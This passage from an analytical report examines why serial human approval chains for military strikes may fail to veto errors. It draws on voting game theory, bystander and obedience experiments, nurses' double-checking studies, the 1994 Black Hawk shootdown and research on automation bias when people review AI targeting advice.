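5. Four favourable readings against one doubt give odds of 12.7 to one, so in the only case where refusing would change anything, the doubter should consent.

An approver early in a visible chain can reason the same way about later approvers. In 2000, Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed that the predictions also hold when people vote in sequence.

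This argument fails if everyone follows it, because when all doubters consent, a consent carries no information and gives no reason to defer to it. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, doubters consent just often enough that each is indifferent between consenting and refusing. The table shows this equilibrium for different numbers of approvers. The last column gives the result if doubters always refused.

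| Approvers | Doubters who consent anyway | Wrongful strikes that go ahead | Justified strikes halted | Wrongful strikes if all doubters refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0% | 0.81% | 76% | 0.81% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.41% | 81% | 0.24% |
| 6 | 15% | 0.44% | 83% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 41% | 0.48% | 86% | 0.0006% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.49% | 88% | almost none |

Adding approvers beyond five no longer reduces the number of wrongful strikes, and it blocks slightly more justified strikes. So many justified strikes are blocked because 70 percent accuracy is poor and one doubt can be enough to stop a strike. Under majority rule, both kinds of error shrink toward zero as the group grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that juries required to be unanimous can convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority.

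### Testing the jury argument

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this in 2000. Participants in groups of three or six each drew a ball that indicated the right answer 70 percent of the time, then voted without seeing the others' votes. Wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal carried the same penalty. When conviction required a unanimous vote, equilibrium theory predicted that a person whose ball indicated innocence would vote to convict 31 percent of the time in a group of three and 65 percent in a group of six. The observed rates were 36 and 48 percent.

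Many people voted to convict against their own evidence, and they did so more often in larger groups, as predicted, which weakened each member's veto. But the increase was smaller than the theory predicted. At the predicted rates of such voting, wrongful convictions would rise from 14 percent with three people to 19 percent with six. At the observed rates, they would fall from about 17 percent to 7 percent, assuming that everyone with a guilty ball votes to convict. In the experiment itself, larger groups also made fewer wrongful convictions under the unanimity rule.

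Most people may also find reasoning about decisive votes too hard to do in their heads. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared people who voted simultaneously with people who voted in sequence. Participants used the votes they could see, but those who voted simultaneously did not reliably work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. In a military chain, visible approvals are therefore a bigger worry than hidden ones.

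A theoretical reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), changes the jury model to allow for mistrials and, separately, for limited communication before the vote. With either change, there are general conditions under which each juror does best to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Both changes have military counterparts, since a refusal may send a target back for more work without ruling it out for good, and approvers can often phone one another.

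Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found some support for the second change. When their groups held a non-binding straw poll first, most participants revealed their evidence honestly and the final votes largely followed the pooled result. Feddersen was less hopeful, telling Chen (2002) in *Judging the Jury Vote* that unanimity in practice seemed not to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. The straw poll was also an easy case because the participants were students with identical goals, whereas an approver who wants the strike to go ahead has a reason to keep a doubt quiet.

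### When everyone knows but objecting is costly

So far each approver has been unsure whether the strike is wrong. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that somebody should act, but each would rather somebody else did. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) proposed the game as a model of diffusion of responsibility.

Suppose that N approvers all recognise that a strike is wrongful. One objection is enough to stop it, and stopping it is worth b to each of them. Anyone who objects loses c, which is less than b. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) sets out the same payoffs, in which a person who acts gets b − c, a person who doesn't act gets b if somebody else does, and everyone gets zero if nobody acts.

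Let x be the chance that any one person stays silent. Objecting gives a sure b − c. Staying silent gives b unless the other N − 1 people are silent too, so it is worth b(1 − xᴺ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two are equal, which means that xᴺ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all N stay silent is then

xᴺ = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table gives the results when objecting costs a fifth of what it saves each person, so that c/b is 0.2.

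| People who could object | Chance that each objects | Chance that nobody objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 12 | 14% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody objects approaches 20 percent. These people gain nothing by waiting for others, because each ends up with b − c on average, the same as if they objected every time. Reducing c, the burden of objecting, can help more than shrinking the group. With three people, halving c cuts the chance that nobody objects from 9 percent to about 3, while removing one person cuts it only to 4.

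In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) ran the game in a laboratory with groups of various sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but the share of groups in which nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, contrary to the prediction.

Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding random noise to people's choices. A little noise has a large effect in a large group. In the table, each of 12 people objects 14 percent of the time. If mistakes and stray impulses raised that to 25 percent, the chance that nobody objects would fall from 17 percent to 3 percent. People also differed widely in how readily they volunteered, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who nearly always does.

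This is encouraging for large chains, but each operator still becomes less ready to object. The participants also knew for certain that a volunteer was needed. The bystander experiments in the next section are closer to real life in that respect.

### Who ends up objecting

The basic game treats everyone alike, but a lawyer whose job is to object probably loses less by objecting than a junior analyst does. Diekmann studied groups whose members differed in what they lost by volunteering and what they gained if someone volunteered. In the equilibrium where people randomise, those who lose the most must volunteer most often. This prediction is counterintuitive, and it did not match the experimental data. People were better at settling on the obvious volunteer than the equilibrium predicts. They still showed some diffusion of responsibility, though, so having an obvious objector doesn't guarantee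 an objection.

Objecting may also become easier when several people do it together, much as Bunn thought that guards might be braver in a group. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a burden that falls steeply with each extra volunteer. If that burden is low enough to begin with, adding people can make it more likely that somebody acts.

Weesie (1994) showed in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when people can see whether anyone else has acted, they must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will go first. Waiting may be harmless in some settings, but a strike can become impossible to recall while everyone waits.

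Bolle and Spiller point out that people in a fixed sequence know when the outcome depends on them. The last approver knows that nobody has refused and that nobody else will get the chance. If objecting is worth the trouble, that person should object, and everyone earlier can rely on that instead of objecting themselves. But the last approver in a strike chain is often a commander reading a list or a crew holding an aimpoint, and may have no evidence of an error. The last approver also sees the most approvals, and so has the most reason to distrust a private doubt.

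### How well the models fit a military chain

Approvals in targeting are usually visible. A target reaches the prioritized list only after vetting and validation, so a commander who sees it there knows that others consented. Objecting also carries a personal risk, since an operator who overrides a system can be blamed if the override turns out badly. The ratio of 0.2 is only an illustration. An awkward phone call may hardly matter to an officer, while a stalled career may matter more than the safety of strangers near a distant yard. If c is greater than b, even a lone approver stays silent.

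The assumption that each approver judged the same question is much weaker. The people who vet a target check the intelligence, but a legal adviser may accept the identification and consider only whether the attack would be lawful. If only one of four earlier approvers examined what the truck was, a later approver who thinks it is a drilling rig should weigh only that one approval against the doubt, and halt the attack.

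Approvers may also weigh the two errors differently. With the same 70 percent evidence, an approver who considers them equally bad should give way after two approvals, while one who considers a wrongful strike 99 times as bad should give way only after seven. Neither commands nor colleagues trying to interpret one another's signatures can easily know these weights.

With alternative paths, a crew that considers when its vote is decisive should be more cautious. If any of three crews can destroy the truck, one crew's decision to fire matters only when the other two hold back. A crew with a favourable reading should therefore decide as if both the others had doubts. On the earlier numbers, the odds are less than even with one favourable reading and two doubts, so the crew should hold fire.

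## Experiments on shared responsibility among people

In the volunteer's dilemma, each person becomes less willing to act as the group grows. Psychologists have measured this drop since the 1960s, first among bystanders and later in chains of command and among nurses who check each other's work.

### One listener, two or five

The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted the research. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the attack without calling the police, though later researchers have questioned this account. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that each neighbour had held back because others were watching too, and tested the idea on students at New York University.

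Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what she believed were other students, but their voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him. Others believed that one or four more people were listening, but could not find out what those people were doing. The main comparison covered 52 women.

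| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim needs only one listener to report the seizure. If listeners decide independently, the chance that at least one does so before the victim's voice cuts out is about 85 percent with one listener, 85 percent with two and 84 percent with five. The victim's chances hardly changed even though each person was less than half as likely to act in a group of five as alone.

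Help came more slowly in the five-listener condition, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, but nobody in that condition had. If a strike left a minute for objections, a timely objection would be much less likely with five such people than with one.

These figures come from very small groups. If one more of the 13 students in the largest group had acted in time, the chance of help from at least one of five listeners would have been 91 percent. If one fewer had, it would have been 73 percent.

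Students who believed that others were listening said afterwards that this had made no difference to them. A command therefore can't find out simply by asking its approvers whether they rely on one another. Many of the students who stayed silent had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that these students had still not decided whether to help when the experiment ended.

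A bystander who can't decide lets the harm continue, but under serial approval, an undecided approver holds up the action. That protection disappears if approving has become a habit or if the command treats silence as consent.

### When company matters less

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. Roughly, this means that a person who would act 80 percent of the time when alone would act about 69 percent of the time with others present.

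The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise faster and more clearly. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were real participants rather than accomplices told to do nothing.

An earlier experiment led by Fischer, described in the British magazine The Psychologist, shows how much danger can change the effect of having another person present. Participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those sitting with another apparent participant. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

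A military approver usually sees an image or a line on a list, far from the people in danger. Nothing on the screen may feel like an emergency, even if the stakes are enormous. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore be a bigger problem in targeting than the findings on dangerous emergencies suggest.

The evidence from real street fights is more hopeful. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In 91 percent of the conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help the victim. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10 percent.

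Philpot and colleagues measured only whether anyone intervened, so the footage can't show whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd. They also counted gestures as small as an open hand, whether or not the fight stopped. Such a gesture may have no effect on a street fight, whereas a single refusal is enough to block authorization in a serial chain.

### Passing on an order

Unlike bystanders, who choose whether to get involved, people in a chain of command already have a part in the action. Stanley Milgram studied such people at Yale in the early 1960s. He told men from the New Haven area to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The victim was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the end.

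Milgram later had an accomplice operate the shock switch while the participant did a supporting job, running the memory test. In this version, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. In another, two accomplices sat beside the participant as fellow teachers and refused to go on, one at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 participants continued to the maximum voltage.

Participants rarely refused when they had a supporting role, but refusal was common among those who saw others refuse. The second result fits Bunn's suggestion that being with others can make people braver. But approvers in a serial chain seldom get this encouragement, because they see only the earlier approvals.

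Open disagreement between superiors had an even stronger effect. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of Milgram's 20 participants continued to the end, and nearly all stopped as soon as the disagreement began.

Some of Milgram's participants suspected that the shocks were fake. Using Milgram's archives, Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The obedience rates may therefore be too high, although suspicion alone doesn't explain why the rates changed so much between versions of the experiment.

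In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann ran an experiment on roughly a hundred Australian students that split the task between a transmitter, who passed on the experimenter's orders, and an executant, who pressed the switch. Among transmitters, 54 percent obeyed to the end, compared with 28 percent of executants. Men obeyed more than women in both roles, but within each sex, transmitters obeyed more than executants.

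Most people in an authorization chain resemble transmitters. The analyst, the reviewer and the commander pass something on, and only the crew fires. If Kilham and Mann's result carries over, the people with the best access to the evidence also find it hardest to refuse.

However, even a reluctant transmitter adds some protection. If transmitters and executants refuse independently at the rates that Kilham and Mann measured, both obey an order only 15 percent of the time. Adding a transmitter would cause more orders to be carried out only if it nearly doubled the executant's rate of obedience.

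### How responsible intermediaries feel

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 40 and 48 participants, using real, mildly painful shocks that the victims had agreed to receive. As commanders, participants were free to order a shock and earn five euro cents for it. As intermediaries, they received the experimenter's orders and passed them to a person with a button.

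Participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from not at all to fully. When commanding a person, they averaged 81 percent in the first study and 76 percent in the second. As intermediaries, they averaged 56 percent in both. In the second study, they felt more responsible when a machine pressed the button for them (86 percent) than when a person did, but the first study found no clear difference.

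The intermediaries were less responsible because the experimenter had chosen the shocks, so their lower ratings don't necessarily reflect a weaker conscience. Caspar and colleagues also compared commanders' and intermediaries' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, and found no difference. They inferred sense of agency from how long the gap between an action and its effect seemed to last. Brain scans of 23 participants showed no reliable difference between the two roles either, though a sample of that size could reveal only a large one.

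Twelve intermediaries in the first study and 13 in the second said they had deliberately disobeyed at least some orders. Ten in each study did so to spare the victim, a total of 20 of the 88 participants. The person with the button always did what the intermediary said, so each intermediary had an effective veto over a small harm, but about three-quarters never used it to protect anyone.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), people who gave coercive orders had a weaker sense of agency, as did those who received them. This suggests that the superior does not take on the responsibility that a subordinate sheds. A chain may therefore contain less felt responsibility in total than one person acting alone would have.

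### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals resemble a military chain more closely than these laboratory experiments do, because nurses are trained and assigned to check, and an error can kill. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. They often want the checks to be independent, meaning that neither nurse tells the other what to expect.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes how her team followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. The rules required independent double checks for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses carried them out for 36, or 1 percent. For another 93 percent, one nurse gave the other information, such as the drug's name, during the check.

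Westbrook's team found 72 errors per 100 doses that two nurses had checked, and 71 per 100 among the 231 doses that lacked a complete double check. These similar rates are only weak evidence that double-checking had no benefit, because the second group was so small. After adjusting for differences between nurses and patients, the team could not rule out a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error.

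Nurses could choose whether to double-check the remaining doses, and did so for about a quarter. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, and the others had 37. Almost none of these voluntary checks were independent either. Perhaps nurses pay more attention when a worry prompts them to ask for help, though the nurses who ask may also be more careful to begin with.

Hospital policies often don't explain what an independent check involves. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined 82 English hospital policies and found that 63 percent required independent checks, but only 26 percent gave further detail about how to do one or why it mattered. One medication safety officer told the researchers that each checker relies more on the other's check than on their own.

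Nurses also cut the check short for practical reasons. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague. Familiarity is another reason. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes a nurse in a children's unit who saw no reason to repeat the process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The staff who reviewed the Minab target entry without correcting it may have reasoned similarly.

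### What a second nurse catches

Few good studies have tested whether double-checking prevents errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

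Simulations can test double-checking more directly, because the experimenters know where the errors are. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. When the vial held the wrong drug, all 21 pairs who double-checked noticed, compared with 12 of the 22 pairs in which one nurse checked alone. When the prescribed dose was wrong for the patient's weight, seven of the 21 noticed, compared with two of the 22.

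Finding these errors required different kinds of work. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from at least two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Finding a mistake in the prescription itself takes critical thinking, because the label will match it. By this definition, a reviewer who only rereads a target folder isn't checking the label "naval facility".

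Westbrook's team later ran a larger simulation with 82 nurses and 640 opportunities to detect planted errors. This time the pairs checked independently. Nurses working alone caught 66 percent of the errors, and pairs caught 78 percent.

Westbrook, who wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks, stresses a different result from the same trial. Individual nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone. This is good evidence that sharing the task weakened each nurse's own check, although the pairs did better overall than nurses working alone.

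Pairing helped experienced nurses, who caught 63 percent of errors alone and 83 percent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73 percent alone and 67 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. Checking separately doesn't remove that problem, because a junior nurse who finds a discrepancy must still point it out.

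In the Australian hospital, each double check also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Westbrook cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped its mandatory double checks and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 patients over 40 months. If those checks had been mostly a formality, dropping them would have removed little protection.

### Is the drop in effort large enough to do harm?

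These experiments can be compared using the break-even rate introduced earlier, at which a group does only as well as one person working alone. The table assumes that people decide independently and, for the nurses, that both members of a pair relax equally.

| Situation | One person alone | Each person in the group | Break-even rate | Chance that someone acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure, two listeners | 85% | 62% | 61% | 85% |
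| Seizure, five listeners | 85% | 31% | 31% | 84% |
| Small attacker, two witnesses | 50% | 6% | 29% | 12% |
| Large attacker, two witnesses | 44% | 40% | 25% | 64% |
| Drug errors, two nurses | 66% | 60% | 42% | 84% |
| Drug errors, two early-career nurses | 73% | 58% | 48% | 82% |

The drop was clearly large enough to make adding a second person harmful only in the case with the small attacker. The seizure experiment was almost exactly at the break-even point. The nurses were well above it, so their reduced effort alone would not have made the second check harmful.

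But actual pairs of nurses caught 78 percent of the errors, not 84. Either the second nurse relaxed more than the first, or the two tended to miss the same errors. If overlapping misses explain the whole gap, the second nurse missed about 55 percent of the errors the first had missed, instead of the usual 40. That rate lies between the moderate and high levels of dependence in Swain and Guttmann's handbook.

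Among the early-career nurses, pairs caught 67 percent, compared with the 82 percent expected if the two nurses' results were independent. The measured drop in effort is too small to explain the gap, so shared mistakes or unspoken doubts probably contributed more to it than laziness did.

Dependence also affects whether a second person helps under the average bystander effect, which was a drop from roughly 80 percent to 69. Two independent people at the lower rate would still catch 90 percent of errors. But if the two were highly dependent, the second person would add nothing, because 69 percent is the break-even rate already worked out for that case.

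The individual's veto weakens in every row. An early-career nurse who missed 27 percent of errors when checking alone missed about 42 percent as the first checker in a pair.

Most of the people in these experiments had no assigned duty and had never met. Training and familiarity should make military crews more willing to act than strangers on an intercom, and Fischer's finding about bystanders who know one another supports this. Rank could make crew members less willing, since they may have to contradict a superior, unlike a student reporting a seizure. The nurses are a better comparison than the bystanders, but they worked in pairs, so their trial is weak evidence about a chain of five or a crew of 19.

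### A trained crew over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15s shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS radar aircraft with a mission crew of 19 was controlling the airspace. The crew had been in contact with the helicopters, and their screens had at times shown friendly symbols for them. The F-15 pilots reported their first radar contact about eight minutes before they fired, and nobody on the AWACS warned them that the contacts might be American.

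Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational scholar, analysed the shootdown in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire* and drew on Darley and Latané to explain the crew's silence. One controller was responsible for aircraft heading to the no-fly zone, and another for aircraft inside it. The helicopters had entered the zone but were still on the first controller's radio frequency, so each controller could regard them as the other's responsibility. Supervisors oversaw both controllers, and extra instructors had joined to help a crew new to the mission. With so many qualified people present, anyone could assume that somebody else was tracking the helicopters.

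Snook's account is persuasive, but he wrote it knowing how the disaster ended. The crew also had unreliable evidence, because the helicopter symbols had come and gone from the screens. Anyone who had forgotten the Black Hawks would have had no doubts to raise, even with a strong sense of duty.

Other checks failed for different reasons. The F-15 pilots queried the helicopters electronically, but the helicopters were transmitting a code meant for use outside the zone because nobody had told their crews to change it. The lead pilot then flew past and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman, who outranked him, to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds and attacked, although the wingman later testified that he had not identified them.

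## How people check when an AI system has already judged

In an AI-assisted chain, an approver's first cue often comes from software. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how such cues affect the checking that follows. The main danger is automation bias. In *Automation*, a research report for NASA, Skitka divides it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem that the machine failed to flag.

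An approver who accepts the label "launcher" for a drilling rig makes a commission error. It is an omission error to assume that a target is sound because the software flagged no problem, as some CENTCOM staff reportedly did before Minab.

Both errors start when the machine gives its judgment before the person has looked at the evidence. Because the machine is usually right, the person looks less closely or not at all. Someone who does look may still discount evidence that the machine is wrong. A clearer picture of the truck would help an approver who looks and can't tell what it is, but not one who never opens the image.

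### Errors beside a mostly reliable machine

Skitka's team had 80 students fly eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

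Students overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events with the aid, compared with 0.18 without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

On average, these students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Warning operators that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check it. The aid still improved the overall score, from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89, so a command that looked only at average performance would consider the aid a success.

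A more recent experiment found a similar result in a task closer to studying images of targets. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the last. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students working after the robot found 3.3.

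The table compares the two experiments. Its last two columns assume that people overlooked nothing the machine had flagged.

| Experiment | Person alone overlooks | Person with machine overlooks, when the machine is silent | Both overlook, share of all problems | Both, if the person stayed as careful as when alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight simulator | 3% | 41% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Circuit boards | 16% | 34% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

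In both experiments, the person and the machine together overlooked fewer problems than the person alone, though only slightly fewer in the simulator. (The table leaves out the wrong instructions the students followed.) But people became much worse at finding the problems the machine had missed, which are the cases where a command most needs a human veto.

The students checking the circuit boards had to move a small window over each blurred picture to see it clearly, so the experimenters could measure how much they inspected and for how long. Students in both groups uncovered almost the whole board, did not rush and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those who checked after the robot looked with less attention. If so, a command can't detect this lower attention by recording how long an approver keeps a target folder open.

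### Adding a second person

Airlines and armed forces often assign two people to one automated system. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to overlook events that the automation had missed (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question.

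If one checker misses 41 percent of unannounced events, as in the simulator experiment, two checkers working independently would together miss as many only if each missed about 64 percent. Unless crew members become that much less careful when they work together, they must tend to miss the same events.

The crew study is more than 25 years old and used simple cockpit aids, but later work suggests the same. The title of Cymek's 2018 paper, "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye", gives the result of an experiment on two people monitoring one automated system.

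People may check less carefully as the first checker gets better. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more defects than someone working alone. But *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites studies in which people did not reduce their effort when their partner was moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder when their partner was poor. Improving the AI in a targeting chain could therefore weaken the human check that follows it, even as the chain makes fewer errors overall.

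### Advice in military decisions

In 2003, U.S. Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents partly to failures in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose case studies include Army and Navy air defense, warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

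Horowitz and Kahn gave a similar task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, half of it wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted their first answer only about half the time. If people changed their answer only when the advice disagreed with them, they did so in about 46 percent of disagreements. Some of those changes corrected a mistake, so this figure measures how much people relied on advice, not bias alone.

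Whether the adviser was human or AI mattered less than one might expect. People switched most often for a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in training, people switched more often for an AI than for a human. People who had done well in practice rounds were generally less willing to switch, except when a well-trained human gave the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate amount of knowledge or experience of AI switched their answers on an AI's advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with almost none and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators rely on AI more. But the study measured the background people already had, not the effect of training, and its participants were members of the public.

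Two experiments from 2025 tested military cadets. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Advice from an aggressive or a cautious AI system influenced their decisions in the difficult cases.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American cadets who had trained for three months alongside a robot or human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of these 30 changed again, 16 of them back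 to their original choice.

Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. If the effect is real, it could strengthen an approver's doubts as well as suppress them, and a system that presented the case for halting might make the approver more willing to refuse. Experienced officers may also be less likely to change their answers than cadets, whose average age in the American study was 19.

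Looking for more evidence does not always correct a machine's mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Participants who researched the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The model is now very old, but people's tendency to look for support for an answer they have already seen predates it, and could affect an approver who checks a "launcher" label by searching for signs of a launcher.

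### Felt and assigned responsibility

The Belgian cadets said they felt less responsible with AI support, whether the AI was aggressive or cautious. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, describes a similar effect in a much simpler game, which Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss used in two online experiments with 123 and 102 participants. Players had to stop a growing circle before it turned red and they lost points. In some rounds, an artificial partner called Bobby would stop the circle if it grew dangerously large.

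People felt less control over the outcome when Bobby could act. When Bobby could only watch, they felt as much control as when they were alone. This suggests that an automatic safety stop could reduce an operator's sense of responsibility more than software that displays a warning. However, a person who reports less control may still press the button just as reliably.

Like Caspar and colleagues, the experimenters also measured sense of agency indirectly, by how long the gap between two events seemed to participants. By this measure, participants' sense of agency was stronger when Bobby could act. The indirect measure and self-reports also diverged for the Belgian cadets, who had a stronger sense of agency by the indirect measure in difficult cases but reported less responsibility. Reported responsibility is probably more relevant to a veto, because objecting is a deliberate act.

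*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these findings. In four studies, 1,801 people considered an imaginary bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team consisted of two people or of a person and an AI system, and nothing showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being that human. The data best supported the explanation that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and so less able to have chosen differently.

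The findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. The Belgian cadets and Bobby's partners felt less responsible with an AI than alone. Nyilasy's participants assigned more responsibility to a person with an AI partner than to one with a human partner. Any partner may reduce responsibility, but an AI partner may reduce it less than a human one does. This explanation fits the earlier finding by Caspar and colleagues that commanders in one study felt more responsible when a machine carried out their order than when a person did.

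The timing also differs, because Nyilasy and colleagues asked who was responsible after harm had occurred, while a veto depends on how responsible the approver feels beforehand. An officer might check a target casually because the software has already approved it, and still receive most of the blame if the strike kills civilians. Officers who foresee that blame may check more carefully, but the bank studies did not test this.

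A 1998 study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and Heers suggests that assigning responsibility may not be enough to make people check automation. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable made them careful, since careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. But a command can't assume that naming a responsible officer on a form will make that officer check more.

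Pilots in the study also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared. After a bad strike, an approver may therefore give investigators an honest but false account of what the screen showed.

### How review becomes routine consent

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of oversight that becomes saturated before people can intervene. This can happen even to a conscientious approver. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, while a glance takes 30 seconds and catches 20 percent. At six proposals an hour, the approver can check every one properly. At 50 an hour, the approver can properly check fewer than four and glance at the rest, which catches only about 24 percent of errors.

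Time pressure also makes advice harder to resist. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were three to four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, where they had less time and the aircraft were less visible.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. After hours of correct targets, an approver may stop expecting a wrong one. A more accurate AI system would make this worse, because it would present fewer wrong targets.

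Armed forces rarely publish how often approvers refuse targets, but hospitals have measured how often doctors override warnings from prescribing software. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of this in 2006 and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible. Commanders could also get into the habit of overriding Maven's new flags.

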